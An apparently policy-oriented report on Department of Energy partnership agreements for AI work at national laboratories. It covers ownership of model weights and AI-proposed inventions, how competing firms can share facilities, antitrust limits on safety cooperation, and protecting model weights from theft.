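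The department revised the templates about three months after it first posted them. Compared with the March version of the Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), the July version changes several terms that affect companies:

| Term | March 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty on intellectual property | The company guarantees that its data infringe nobody's rights | The company guarantees this only to the best of its knowledge, after reasonable checks |
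| Claims the company must cover | Death, injury and damage to property or the environment | Claims of any kind resulting from the project |
| Government licence for the American Science Cloud | In one of the two patent clauses | In both |
| Open projects | No separate bridge agreement | A bridge agreement that requires open-source release |
| Time to sign the project agreements | 90 days | 30 days |

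The weaker warranty helps AI companies, which train their base models on so much text that they cannot easily check the rights to all of it. Authors and publishers have sued several of these companies for using their work this way. But the broader duty to cover claims may cancel much of the benefit. If a publisher sued the government over a model's training data, the company could have to pay even if it had not broken its warranty, unless the government was directly at fault.

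The company must also certify that it has reviewed the datasets and pre-trained models behind anything it delivers, and must keep the licensing records for the department to inspect. The July template for projects paid by milestone lets the company certify its rights to the best of its knowledge, but the template for projects that reimburse costs still requires it to certify them without that qualification.

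The changes did not affect the five-year period or the three arrangements for fine-tuned weights. A team has only 30 days to sign, which leaves little time to choose among the arrangements.

### Do the agreements meet the 2025 order?

The executive order that launched Genesis required the Energy Secretary to develop standard partnership agreements, including agreements on sharing data and models. The White House also wanted clear policies on ownership, licensing, trade secrets and commercialisation, "including innovations arising from AI-directed experiments."

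The sample agreements do most of this for one funding competition. They define AI models and weights, protect secrets for a stated period and let partners choose from several ownership terms. The department has also begun adding matching terms to the laboratories' own contracts. Besides Fermilab's clause, Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Contract No. DE-SC0012704 Modification No. 0352* (2026) adds one with the same title. Fermilab's clause applies only to work under this competition, so an AI company wanting to train a commercial model at a laboratory could not simply rely on it.

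The samples are least useful for AI-directed experiments, because their patent clauses are largely the standard Bayh-Dole text and have no special rule for inventions that an AI system proposes.

### From a base model to a new material

Suppose a company brings a base model to Argonne and uses one of the laboratory's supercomputers to train it further on Argonne's X-ray measurements. The new model proposes a material for battery electrodes, and an Argonne chemist makes and tests it. The table shows who would likely own what, assuming a human counts as the inventor.

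| Route | Base model | Laboratory data | New weights | New material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRADA | Company | Laboratory or government; company may use it for the project | Depends on the agreement and who did the training | The inventor's employer; company can negotiate a licence if that is the laboratory |
| Paid work | Company | No change; company needs permission to use it | Usually the company | Usually the company |
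| Proprietary use | Company | Not included; company needs a separate agreement | Company, if its staff do the training | Company, if its staff are the inventors |
| Genesis agreement | Company | Laboratory or government; company may use it for the project | One of the three arrangements | The inventor's employer; company can negotiate a licence if that is the laboratory |

The company keeps ownership of the base model on every route, but fine-tuning can make this hard to enforce. Ordinary fine-tuning produces a complete model that keeps most of the base model's abilities, so anyone with a copy of the battery model would also have much of the original. Even if Argonne had given up by contract the right to use the base model after the project, the company would have to trust it to delete its copy.

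One solution is to leave the base model's weights unchanged and train a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, that changes how the model behaves. Argonne could then own the adapter while the company owned the base model. But the adapter would be useless without the base model, so Argonne would want a licence to the base model that lasted beyond the project.

The company could face a similar problem with Argonne's data. Under the Genesis terms, it may use the laboratory's contributions only for the project. It may use the laboratory's new results both for the project and for internal, non-commercial research, but has to coordinate with the laboratory before commercialising them. A company that hopes to add the cleaned X-ray data to the training set for its next commercial model should therefore secure the right to do so in writing.

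Ownership of the material depends most on the role of Argonne's chemist. If she is the sole inventor, Argonne's operator can own the patent under a CRADA or a Genesis agreement, even though the company's model proposed the material. The company would have an option to negotiate an exclusive licence in an agreed field at a reasonable price.

If a company researcher is a joint inventor, the two sides own the patent together. American patent law lets each owner use or license the invention without the other's consent and without sharing the income, so Argonne could license the material to the company's main competitor unless the two had agreed otherwise. Paid work would avoid this problem because the company can usually take title even to the chemist's invention. A company that mainly wants the material may therefore find it worth paying the laboratory's full costs.

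### Are weights data, software or a trade secret?

Government contracts often treat data and software differently, and model weights resemble both. Weights look like data because they are a long list of numbers that does nothing until a program reads it, but they also determine what the program does, much as ordinary code would. Federal purchasing rules add a further complication by excluding databases from the definition of software.

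The Department of Energy's templates define data as recorded information in any form and let the company protect any data it generates while creating a model. The weights of a new model almost certainly count as such data.

The base model's position is less clear. The data appendix lets a company label its existing secrets as limited rights data but excludes software from that category. It defines a separate category for private software, "restricted computer software", but provides no label for it. If base-model weights count as software, a company that delivered them might have no authorised way to mark them as secret. The main agreement, which overrides the appendix if they conflict, defines limited rights data without excluding software. The company could therefore reasonably argue that the weights qualify, but it would be safer to name them in the contract or not deliver them.

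Copyright is also a weak form of protection for model weights, because it requires a human author and a computer sets the weights automatically during training. The people who chose the data and designed the training process may have contributed enough to count as authors, but the law is unsettled. Under the open bridge agreement, the parties nevertheless claim copyright in the weights and release them under a copyright licence. If no copyright existed, the contract would still bind the parties, but anyone else who downloaded the weights might be free to ignore the licence's conditions.

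Trade secret law fits model weights best because it protects valuable information in any form. A company can rely on it without settling whether its weights are data or software, since both can be trade secrets. But once the government has unlimited rights to a delivered model, it can publish the weights, which would end the protection.

### Who is the inventor when an AI proposes the idea?

Under American patent law, only a human can be an inventor. A federal appeals court confirmed this in 2022, in a case about two patent applications that named an AI system, DABUS, as the sole inventor. The court did not decide how much a person must contribute when an AI helps.

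The US Patent and Trademark Office first issued guidance on who counts as the inventor of an AI-assisted invention in February 2024. It borrowed a test that courts use for joint inventors and asked whether a person had contributed significantly to the invention. In November 2025 it replaced that guidance with a version that treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a research database. The revised guidance applies the ordinary test of conception, which requires a person to have formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. The joint-inventor test now applies only when two or more people may have invented something together.

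The new guidance is simpler, but the battery example is still hard. Courts have held that conceiving a chemical compound requires knowing both its structure and a workable way to make it. If the model gave only a formula and the Argonne chemist worked out how to make the material, she has a fairly good claim to be the inventor. If the model also gave a recipe that worked the first time, her claim is much weaker. A company researcher who had directed the model towards a narrow family of compounds might also have a claim, but asking it for "a better battery material" would probably not be enough.

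If nobody conceived the material, nobody can patent it. The government would also lose most of its rights, because the free licence, march-in rights and the manufacturing rule all apply to patentable inventions. The formula would then be treated as data. The Genesis templates include a model's outputs among the "AI artifacts" that belong to whoever develops them, so the company or the laboratory could own the record of the prediction and keep it secret for a while. But neither could stop a competitor from making the same material after discovering it independently or working out its composition from a finished battery.

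The company and Argonne would therefore both have reason to keep detailed records of what their employees asked, chose and changed. If the department approves, they could also agree in advance who will own materials that the model proposes, whichever side employs the inventor. The sample agreements do not include such a clause.

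## Can rival companies share a facility and keep their secrets?

A contract can settle who owns a model or an invention, but it cannot make engineers forget what they learned about a competitor's work. If two AI companies worked at the same site, each would want to know who could enter its building, which laboratory staff also worked for the other company and what they would remember. Reactor developers have faced this problem at Idaho National Laboratory, and chipmakers have faced it at shared research sites since the 1980s. Rivals have generally been able to share land, machines and early research with few known leaks, but they have been much less willing to share the work that gives their products an advantage over competitors'.

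### Reactor developers at Idaho

Idaho National Laboratory, which a Battelle subsidiary runs for the Energy Department, helps many companies develop new reactors at the same time. Poneman, in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, suggests that the department could support competing AI companies in the same way. According to Poneman, a former deputy energy secretary who later ran a nuclear fuel company, the laboratory protects each developer with strict confidentiality agreements and separate teams of its own scientists.

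GAIN's *Funding Opportunities* (2019), a guide from the Energy Department's programme for giving nuclear companies access to its laboratories, describes how a company can arrange to work with one. The company can first sign a nondisclosure agreement, which lets it explain its technical problem before the two sides agree on a project. It then signs a contract for the work, such as a CRADA for joint research. Companies can also apply for vouchers, usually worth $50,000 to $500,000, that pay for a laboratory's work. GAIN tells applicants to leave secrets out of their applications and normally refuses to negotiate the terms. This arrangement suits a small company in a hurry. The reactor developer Oklo has used four vouchers, and its chief executive told Idaho National Laboratory that they had helped it move much faster. An AI company with more at stake would probably want to negotiate its own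 terms.

As in a Genesis project, the company must mark its secrets if it wants the department's employees to protect them, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Cooperative Research and Development Agreements*. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose such information without authority. But most people at Idaho work for the contractor, so the operating contract and their employment agreements probably matter more.

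Separate teams are harder to arrange than confidentiality agreements, because a laboratory has a limited number of experts. Hiller (2023), in *Meet the Idaho National Laboratory experts supporting TerraPower's advanced reactor development*, describes five specialists who led Idaho's work for TerraPower, a company building a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming. The specialist in charge of testing TerraPower's fuel was also the laboratory's technical lead for tests that simulate accidents. Another developer needing such a test might well have to rely on the same person.

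Rival companies may also share managers. Brad Tomer directs the National Reactor Innovation Center (NRIC), the part of the laboratory that helps companies build and test their first reactors. He said in an interview for *Launching into tomorrow* (Geiger, 2026) that each developer gets a technical programme manager who acts as part of its team, but that some managers cover several projects. For a related group of demonstration reactors, NRIC's *Advanced Reactor Demonstration Projects* describes monthly and quarterly meetings where coordinators discuss challenges and lessons learned with the laboratory's leaders. A senior manager who hears about one company's failed approach could steer another company away from it without disclosing any document.

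The companies' buildings are easier to keep apart. NRIC has set aside 2,000 acres for new projects and expects 10 to 15 in the first round, some of them at sites elsewhere in the country. At the Idaho site, developers will lease their own plots and can pay for extra security and fire protection, according to Atomic Insights' *Atomic Show #349*. In October 2025, before announcing the plan, NRIC asked developers what drawbacks they saw in sharing a site. Its *Request for Information (RFI)* (2025) warned them not to reveal secrets in their answers without a nondisclosure agreement.

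Some equipment is too expensive to duplicate, so companies take turns. World Nuclear News' *Westinghouse, Radiant to perform first US microreactor tests* reports that the department conditionally chose Westinghouse and a startup, Radiant, for the first tests in DOME, a converted reactor containment building. Taking turns keeps the two designs separate, but one company has to wait. In 2025 it was unclear whether either company had priority, or which would go first, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Developers can apply now to test a fueled reactor in NRIC's DOME*. Radiant later got the first slot, planned for 2026. A delay of several months is tolerable for a reactor that will run for decades, but an AI company could lose its lead in that time.

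### Known leaks and lawsuits

No reactor developer is publicly known to have accused Idaho National Laboratory of passing the developer's secrets to a competitor. This is encouraging, but it is fairly weak evidence that the laboratory keeps those secrets safe. A company may never learn why a competitor solved a problem quickly. A company that depends on the laboratory's test reactors also has good reason to complain in private.

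Knowledge moves between organisations when people change jobs. Yasir Arafat led the design of a small reactor called eVinci at Westinghouse, then ran MARVEL, a microreactor project at Idaho National Laboratory. In 2023 he became chief technology officer of a startup, Aalo Atomics. Loszak (2023), in *Yasir Arafat of INL's MARVEL to Join Aalo Atomics as CTO*, describes the company's first reactor as "inspired by MARVEL". Westinghouse now competes with a company whose technical chief learned much of his trade at Westinghouse, though nothing suggests that he misused anyone's secrets, and the government wants public research to reach industry.

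According to Courthouse News, the Idaho laboratory's operator accused a former employee of copying software that cost about $1.5 million to develop and using it to build a competing product. The software detects intruders in power grid networks. At another Energy Department laboratory, the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, a subcontractor brought trade secret claims against the operator. A judge dismissed the remaining claims in 2014 because another judge had already rejected them, according to *MRIGlobal Dodges Remaining DOE Lab Trade Secrets Claims* (Russell-Kraft, 2014).

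The clearest proven leak comes from the Air Force. A small company, Spectrum Sciences and Software, had spent its own money improving a conveyor on which crews assemble bombs. It signed a CRADA so that it could test the improvements with the Air Force, and the agreement listed what it considered secret. The Air Force then decided to buy a new conveyor from whichever company made the best offer. The Department of Energy's *Spectrum Sciences & Software, Inc. v. United States*, a set of training slides on the case, recounts what went wrong:

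- The Air Force put people who had worked with Spectrum on the team buying the new conveyor, although others were available.
- The engineer who drafted the specifications looked at Spectrum's work after being told not to.
- A contracting officer opened a proposal from Spectrum despite instructions to set it aside, and it circulated among the buying team.
- The Air Force sent outside companies a draft specification that included Spectrum's improvements.

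A competitor won the contract. Spectrum sued, and in 2008 Judge Allegra of the Court of Federal Claims found that the government had broken its promises. The court eventually awarded $1,211,754 in damages.

The Air Force had reasonable rules, but its staff ignored them, partly because they were both Spectrum's partners and its potential customers. An AI company would face this risk if laboratory staff who had seen its unreleased model later helped the government choose between that model and a competitor's. The company could sue after a leak, but it would have to prove how much the secret was worth and wait years for damages.

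### Three chipmakers and three laboratories

In 1997 three competing chipmakers, Intel, AMD and Motorola, agreed to pay for joint research at three national laboratories. They wanted a better form of lithography, the process that uses light to print circuits on silicon. Shorter wavelengths can print finer circuits, and the laboratories had been experimenting with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light since the late 1980s. Government funding was shrinking, and the chipmakers feared the technology would be lost.

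Their joint company, EUV LLC, signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with Livermore, Sandia and Lawrence Berkeley. The company promised $250 million over three years, which covered all the costs, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Industry funds DOE lithography development* (1997). Other American companies could join for at least $5 million. The partners later extended the work to 2005 and authorised up to $65 million more. Sandia Lab News' *EUVL CRADA extended to 2005* calls the agreement the Department of Energy's largest CRADA ever.

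The three companies could cooperate because none of them planned to sell lithography machines. They wanted equipment makers to build machines that each chipmaker would buy and use in its own way. They kept their chip designs and most of their manufacturing methods in-house. However, Sandia National Laboratories' *Extreme Ultra Violet Lithography (EUVL) Milestone Celebration Background* reports that laboratory researchers learned Intel's proprietary methods for reducing risk and later took this experience to other projects. Sandia presents this as a benefit, but an AI company might see it as a leak if the methods concerned how to train a model.

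As in any CRADA, the partners had to agree who would own each invention, and the government kept its free licence. In *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology*, a report for Congress, Schacht and McLoughlin (1998) explain that the laboratories also had to give preference to partners that agreed to manufacture substantially in the United States, though the department could accept other benefits to the economy instead. EUV LLC was soon negotiating licences with equipment makers, including Nikon of Japan.

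Nikon's involvement caused a political dispute. The company had about half the world market for lithography equipment, while American suppliers had less than a tenth. Four Democratic congressmen sent the Energy Secretary 23 questions, objecting that Nikon and the Dutch company ASML would gain "unprecedented access" to nuclear weapons laboratories, according to AIP's *Congressional Challenge to DOE/Intel CRADA; DOE Hearing* (1997). Supporters replied that the chipmakers were paying for the research and should be free to choose the best manufacturer, and that export controls would still apply.

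The department kept Nikon out but admitted ASML in 1999, after the company promised to do some of its research and manufacturing in the United States. Silicon Valley Group, an American equipment maker, also joined, but ASML bought it in 2001, which left no large American company competing to develop EUV lithography. The technology still needed many years and billions of dollars, including money that Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC invested in ASML in 2012. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) dates the first electronic products made with EUV to 2019.

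ASML is still the only company that sells EUV machines, which cost roughly $350 million each. American companies supply important parts, and ASML owns the American maker of the laser light source. In late 2025 the US government was putting $150 million into xLight, a startup that hopes to improve on part of the machine, according to insideHPC's *Taking on ASML* (2025).

The partnership gave the chipmakers the machine they wanted, and there is no publicly known leak of one member's secrets to another. It did not produce an American supplier, because nothing in the arrangement stopped a foreign licensee from outlasting the other licensees and buying one of them. A government that hosted AI research for national advantage would have to decide beforehand who could license the results and who could later buy the licensees.

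### SEMATECH, Albany and imec

SEMATECH showed how reluctant chipmakers are to share manufacturing secrets. Fourteen American companies founded it in 1987 to catch up with Japanese competitors, and the government contributed about $100 million a year until 1996. The members sent engineers to a shared factory in Austin, Texas, and at first planned to develop manufacturing processes together. Several did not want to share their best methods, so SEMATECH turned to improving the equipment and materials that all its members bought from suppliers.

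Albany NanoTech, in New York, is closer to a GOCO laboratory. The state paid for much of the site, and a state-backed nonprofit runs it. Companies such as IBM, Samsung and the equipment makers Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron share production-scale machines there that they would otherwise each have to buy. IBM made an early two-nanometre test chip there in 2021.

In the most serious known dispute over secrets from Albany, the chipmaker GlobalFoundries sued IBM in 2023, alleging that IBM had given Intel and a Japanese company, Rapidus, technology that IBM and GlobalFoundries had developed together there. GlobalFoundries said it had acquired the exclusive right to license this technology when it bought IBM's chip business in 2015. IBM denied the claims, and the companies settled in January 2025 without publishing the terms. Tighter security at the site would not have prevented this dispute,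 because both companies already knew the technology.

imec, a research centre in Leuven, Belgium, has perhaps the clearest rules. The Flemish government founded it in 1984 and still provides part of its budget. Chipmakers that compete fiercely, including Intel, Samsung and TSMC, pay to join its research programmes and send engineers to work there. imec broadly divides the results into three tiers:

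| Result | Owner | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| General results of a programme | imec | Every partner in the programme |
| Results a partner's engineers helped to produce | imec and that partner | Both owners, and often other partners under licence |
| Work for one partner's own products | That partner | That partner only |

At imec, a company shares the cost of general research with its competitors, then takes the results home or buys private work to adapt them. imec does not sell chips, so its partners don't have to worry that it will use their secrets to compete with them. It also has to keep their trust to stay in business. An AI company that operated a shared laboratory would have neither advantage, because it would be competing with the companies that used it.

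### Would the same conditions hold for frontier AI?

In these chip partnerships, most of the shared research was years from a product, the equipment cost more than one company wanted to pay, and the partners could agree on where joint work ended and private work began. Frontier AI only partly meets these conditions.

AI research can reach products much faster than EUV research did. The first devices made with EUV came 22 years after the 1997 agreement, so a company that learned something at the start had no quick way to use it against a partner. A better AI training method can go straight into the next model, which may be only months away. Even safety research can be close to the product. Training models on human ratings of their answers began largely as research on making AI do what people want, and it helped turn language models into useful chatbots.

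Large AI computers cost far more than a lithography machine, but the richest companies can afford their own. They might still share a grid connection or a site with a nuclear reactor, though this would give them no reason to do research together.

A contract can specify who owns a file of weights, a dataset or a piece of code, but it is much harder to define ownership of an idea that a researcher can explain in two sentences. Sometimes a rival only needs to know that an approach works to reproduce it. In September 2024, OpenAI showed that models could become much better at mathematics by learning to reason at length before answering, but kept the details secret. By January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had published a model with similar abilities, along with an account of its training.

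Pay also shows how much companies value know-how. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites a report that Meta hired an Apple researcher with a pay package of more than $200 million. California, where many of the leading AI companies are based, does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. A shared site would make recruitment even easier, because each company could see what the others' employees were good at. Agreeing not to recruit from one another would be legally risky, since American antitrust law also covers agreements between employers.

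Rival AI companies already share computing facilities, since Anthropic rents some of its computers from Google. Google has a strong interest in keeping Anthropic's trust because it has invested in the company and earns money from the arrangement. This is better evidence about AI than anything from the chip industry, and it suggests a government could act as landlord to several frontier companies. But Anthropic's researchers do not work alongside Google's or explain their unpublished methods to them, so the arrangement is weak evidence about joint research.

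Some joint work would fit the chip industry's pattern. AI companies could develop tests for dangerous abilities, study why chips fail in large clusters or find ways to protect data centres from intruders. Every company needs this work, and few customers choose a model because of it. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's already public models for unsafe behaviour. Testing unreleased models would be more useful because the developer could fix any problems before release, but the tester would learn what its competitor was about to sell.

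### Keeping tenants apart by technical means

The safest technical arrangement is to give each company its own cluster, meaning a group of computers linked by a fast network, with separate storage, doors and administrators. The companies might share only the power supply and the cooling. This is much like a commercial data centre with several tenants, which cloud companies have long experience of running. But separate clusters remove one of the main attractions of a shared site, because two companies that each get half of a giant computer cannot train a model that needs all of it.

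Rival companies could take turns on the whole machine, as reactor developers do at DOME. Between turns, the operator would have to erase every disk and check the software that controls the hardware. A training run can last months, and companies often restart runs that go wrong, so they would constantly argue over the schedule.

Encryption can reduce how much a tenant has to trust the operator. FAI's *A response to Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models*, a think tank's advice to the Energy Department on the Genesis Mission, recommends two methods:

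- **Trusted execution environments** are protected areas inside a chip. The system encrypts data outside the protected area, so an administrator cannot simply read it from memory. Before sending its key, the company can ask the chip for a signed report on the hardware and software it is running. Recent Nvidia AI chips have this feature.
- **Homomorphic encryption** lets a computer calculate with data that stays encrypted throughout. The operator never sees the data, even during the calculation. But the method is thousands of times slower than ordinary computing, or worse, which rules it out for training a frontier model.

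FAI does not discuss the limits of trusted execution environments, which are important for a shared site. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company showed that they could extract secret keys from protected areas on current Intel and AMD processors by placing a device costing under $1,000 between the processor and its memory. With the stolen keys, they could also undermine the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. Intel and AMD do not promise to stop attackers with physical access to the machine, which the operator's technicians have every day. Trusted execution environments therefore protect a company better against other tenants and remote administrators than against the facility's operator.

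Even if the encryption works, the operator can see how many chips a company uses, how much electricity they draw and for how long. From this it can estimate how much computation went into a new model and when training finished, which would both be valuable to a competitor. The operator must collect this data to run the site, but it can protect the data by limiting which employees see it.

Access logs, which record who opened which door or file, deter people from looking where they should not and help investigators after a leak. If the Air Force had kept good logs, Spectrum would have found it easier to prove who had read its designs. But logs do not record conversations between engineers, and an administrator with enough authority may be able to alter them, so a company should keep its own copy.

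### What antitrust law allows

Antitrust law, which protects competition, poses little risk to companies that only rent separate buildings from the same landlord. The risk grows when competitors agree on what to do. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on such agreements, bans those that restrain trade. According to Felstead, courts apply one of two main tests. They condemn some agreements automatically, such as those that fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, and judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm.

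Congress passed what is now the National Cooperative Research and Production Act in 1984 to encourage joint research, and extended it to joint production in 1993. The act requires courts to judge contracts to carry out a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason, which means weighing their effects on competition instead of treating them as automatically illegal. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), anyone who wins an antitrust suit against them over the venture can recover only actual damages, instead of the usual triple damages. The act explicitly covers setting up and running a facility for joint research, so it would apply to much of what companies might do together at a shared laboratory.

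The act does not grant immunity, and it excludes several kinds of agreement. The table applies Felstead's analysis to AI companies.

| Agreement | Likely test in court | Does the act help? |
|---|---|---|
| Developing safety tests together | Rule of reason | Probably |
| Sharing reports of safety incidents | Rule of reason | Probably, if a research contract covers it |
| Pausing development when a model proves dangerous | Possibly automatic condemnation | Probably not |
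| Setting a minimum price for safer models | Automatic condemnation | No |
| Leaving business customers to one company and consumers to another | Automatic condemnation | No |

Joint development of a commercial frontier model has a less certain legal status. The act covers joint production, but if several of the leading companies replaced their separate models with a shared one, a court could easily find that the harm to competition outweighed the benefits.

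A shared site could also reveal companies' release plans to their competitors by accident. If each company could see when the others had booked the computer, it could often guess when their next models were due. Competitors should not exchange plans for prices or release dates, because this makes it easier for them to stop competing without any formal agreement. The operator would therefore need to keep the bookings confidential.

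Felstead looks most closely at agreements to pause. A company that pauses without any agreement probably does not violate antitrust law. If several companies sign a contract to stop whenever one of their models fails a test, a court might treat the contract as an illegal limit on output. Using an independent auditor would strengthen their argument for the rule of reason but would not guarantee that a court accepted it. A pause required by law would not violate antitrust law, but informal encouragement from officials would not protect the companies. The Supreme Court held in a 1940 case about oil companies that officials' tacit approval gave no immunity, so AI companies could not assume that an agreement was legal because it was made in a government laboratory.

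Felstead thinks that most safety cooperation would survive in court, but that uncertainty discourages companies from trying it. Anthropic has asked regulators for clearer guidance. How much cooperation the law has actually prevented is hard to tell, because companies also have commercial reasons to keep their research to themselves. As of November 2025, Felstead saw several ways to reduce the uncertainty:

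- **Amend the cooperative research act.** Congress could allow agreed pauses if they respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and are open to review.
- **Exempt the sharing of safety information.** A 2015 law already lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for risks from frontier models.
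- **Issue new guidelines.** The Justice Department and the FTC had guidelines on cooperation between competitors from 2000 until they withdrew them in December 2024. New ones could say explicitly that joint safety research is acceptable.
- **Use business reviews.** Companies can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. The department may decline to answer, and it can change its mind later.

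Felstead favors the information-sharing exemption, and it would probably help everyday cooperation on safety the most. It would need careful limits, since almost any fact about what a new model can do also bears on its risks, and companies could use the exemption to trade commercial secrets. The draft would let the government ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. The 2015 law is also a slightly discouraging precedent, because Congress let it lapse for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025.

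Guidelines and business reviews would be quicker because they do not need Congress. But they bind neither the courts nor private companies, and a competitor left out of the shared laboratory could still sue.

Voluntary agreements under section 708 of the Defense Production Act may suit a government site best, though Felstead mentions them only briefly, as a subject for future work. The section lets the President arrange such agreements among companies for national defence and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The government would have to take part in making the agreement and supervise how the companies carried it out, and at a government laboratory its officials would already be on site.

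## Would a government site keep AI models from being stolen?

A company can sue a competitor that steals its model, but suing a foreign intelligence service rarely helps. The national laboratories have protections that companies lack, but their security record is worse than people who want to host AI there often suggest. These advocates argue that the laboratories have protected nuclear secrets for about eighty years and could protect model weights too. Even at the start, however, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who helped design the first atomic bombs at Los Alamos, was spying for the Soviet Union.

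### What a secure site adds

A secure government site usually combines four kinds of protection:

- **Guards and barriers** keep outsiders away from the buildings and machines.
- **Clearances** limit who can see secrets. Investigators look into each person's finances, foreign contacts, travel and drug use, and lying to them can be a crime.
- **Isolated networks** have no connection to the internet, which makes it much harder to copy anything from a distance.
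- **Counterintelligence** officers look for spies among the staff and warn employees about approaches from foreign agents.

A company can hire guards and build an isolated network on its own. But it can't grant security clearances, and it can see secret intelligence about who is targeting it only if the government shares that intelligence.

The best-known scale for this kind of security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. The lowest two of the scale's five levels amount to good ordinary practice and do not cover dishonest employees. The table describes the other three and gives the newest estimates of how long AI companies would need to reach them, from *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

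| Level | Whom it should usually stop | Some of what it requires | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal hacking groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access to the weights; a programme to detect insiders | About one year |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking agencies | Critical protections built into hardware; four independent layers of security | Two to three years |
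| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers; protection equal to that for top secret material | At least five years, with government help |

Gekker and colleagues think companies can pay for SL3 and SL4 themselves but can't achieve SL5 without the state. RAND had already concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

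These estimates are rough. RAND's experts largely agreed about the lower levels, but some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The 2026 estimates are not an independent check, because Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav worked on both reports. Lahav also co-founded Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and governments. The 2026 paper discloses that Irregular could profit from the paper's recommendations, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias.

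Isolation also works much better for a nuclear weapon design than for a commercial product. Only a few people need to see the design, but millions of customers use a model like Claude over the internet. RAND therefore exempts weights in commercial use from complete isolation and recommends developing hardware that would let a model answer questions without exposing its weights. Until such hardware exists, a government site could protect a model very well during training but would lose most of that advantage on the day of release, when the company copies the weights to ordinary data centres, where a thief could steal them instead.

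The site would still protect models that the company had not released or had decided were too dangerous to release, and this might be its most useful role.

### Does government help require a government site?

Gekker and colleagues describe five kinds of partnership between governments and AI companies:

- **Infrastructure:** building secure computing facilities, possibly to military specifications.
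- **Knowledge-sharing:** having government experts test a company's defences.
- **Research:** developing security methods that companies have little reason to pay for.
- **Regulation:** setting standards that companies must meet or gain something by meeting.
- **Finance:** subsidising expensive protection.

One argument for a government site is that companies spend too little on the highest levels of security because each extra layer costs more, while much of the benefit goes to the country as a whole. The Energy Department's laboratories have been called "natural starting points" for secure computing because they already protect nuclear materials and weapons information.

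Only the infrastructure partnership might need a government site. Defence contractors already do secret work in their own buildings under a facility clearance, and Gekker and colleagues propose helping AI companies get one. The experts they consulted ranked partnerships sixth in importance among possible AI security priorities, but did not put them among the ten most cost-effective. Better background checks for AI staff ranked tenth for cost-effectiveness.

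Builders of private data centres can also plan for the highest level of security. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first draft written with AI companies and government partners, concentrates on measures that take years to arrange, such as construction and buying hardware. A company that wanted this protection at Portsmouth, where OpenAI's first data centres are due in 2028, would have to plan much of it before building starts, whoever owned the land.

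### The case for a national project

The most detailed security argument for moving AI development to special sites is *America's Superintelligence Project*, by Harris and Harris (2025) of Gladstone AI, a company that works on AI and national security. Over a year, they interviewed more than a hundred people, including AI researchers, former intelligence officers and special forces soldiers, about how the government might back a project to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at every task).

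Harris and Harris think Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI companies. If so, the United States has no real lead over China, because China can take whatever the companies discover. They don't expect the companies to solve this, since competition rewards speed and the companies' researchers dislike being watched. They also don't think existing data centres can be adapted to resist a determined state. They want new ones in remote areas, designed with the intelligence agencies from the start and staffed by people who have passed thorough background checks.

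They suggest the Energy Department as the most likely owner. But most of the specialists they interviewed, including some in government, doubted that the government could run such a project day to day. Officials would supervise the project and monitor its security, and the companies would supply the technical expertise. The government would also have to pay for the security, because investors would not.

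It is hard to know how much of this to believe. Outsiders can't check the claim that spies are in every company, because most of the interviewees are anonymous and the report blacks out many passages. People who have spent their careers breaking into buildings and networks may also tend to see weaknesses everywhere. But the report's estimates of timing agree fairly well with later work. One of its experts thought SL4 would take at least eighteen months to two years and a "massive investment", and several thought SL5 would need entirely new buildings.

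Some of Harris and Harris's findings count against relying on a special site. Nobody they spoke to thought that a project using so much electricity could be hidden, so the site would attract spies and saboteurs. Many parts of a modern data centre come from China, and a government site built with them would have some of the same weaknesses. Harris and Harris conclude that no site, however secure, would be enough and that the United States would also have to disrupt Chinese AI projects, which they admit could provoke retaliation.

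Researchers' ideas are even harder to guard than weights. Current and former AI company researchers told Harris and Harris that a single insight could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. A follow-up RAND study also finds training methods harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A remote site would help only if the researchers worked there too and rarely discussed their work elsewhere.

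### Los Alamos in 1999

In the 1990s American intelligence officials began to suspect that China had obtained secret information about the W88, a warhead for submarine missiles. The investigation centred on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos, who lost his job in March 1999. In May a congressional committee reported that China had stolen secrets about the W88 and six other warheads.

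The government jailed Lee for nine months, mostly in solitary confinement, but never charged him with giving secrets to China. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secret information, and the judge apologised to him for the way the government had treated him.

President Clinton asked the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999), led by the former senator Warren Rudman, to review security at the weapons laboratories. Its panel interviewed more than a hundred people and concluded that the Energy Department had the worst record on secrecy its members had ever seen.

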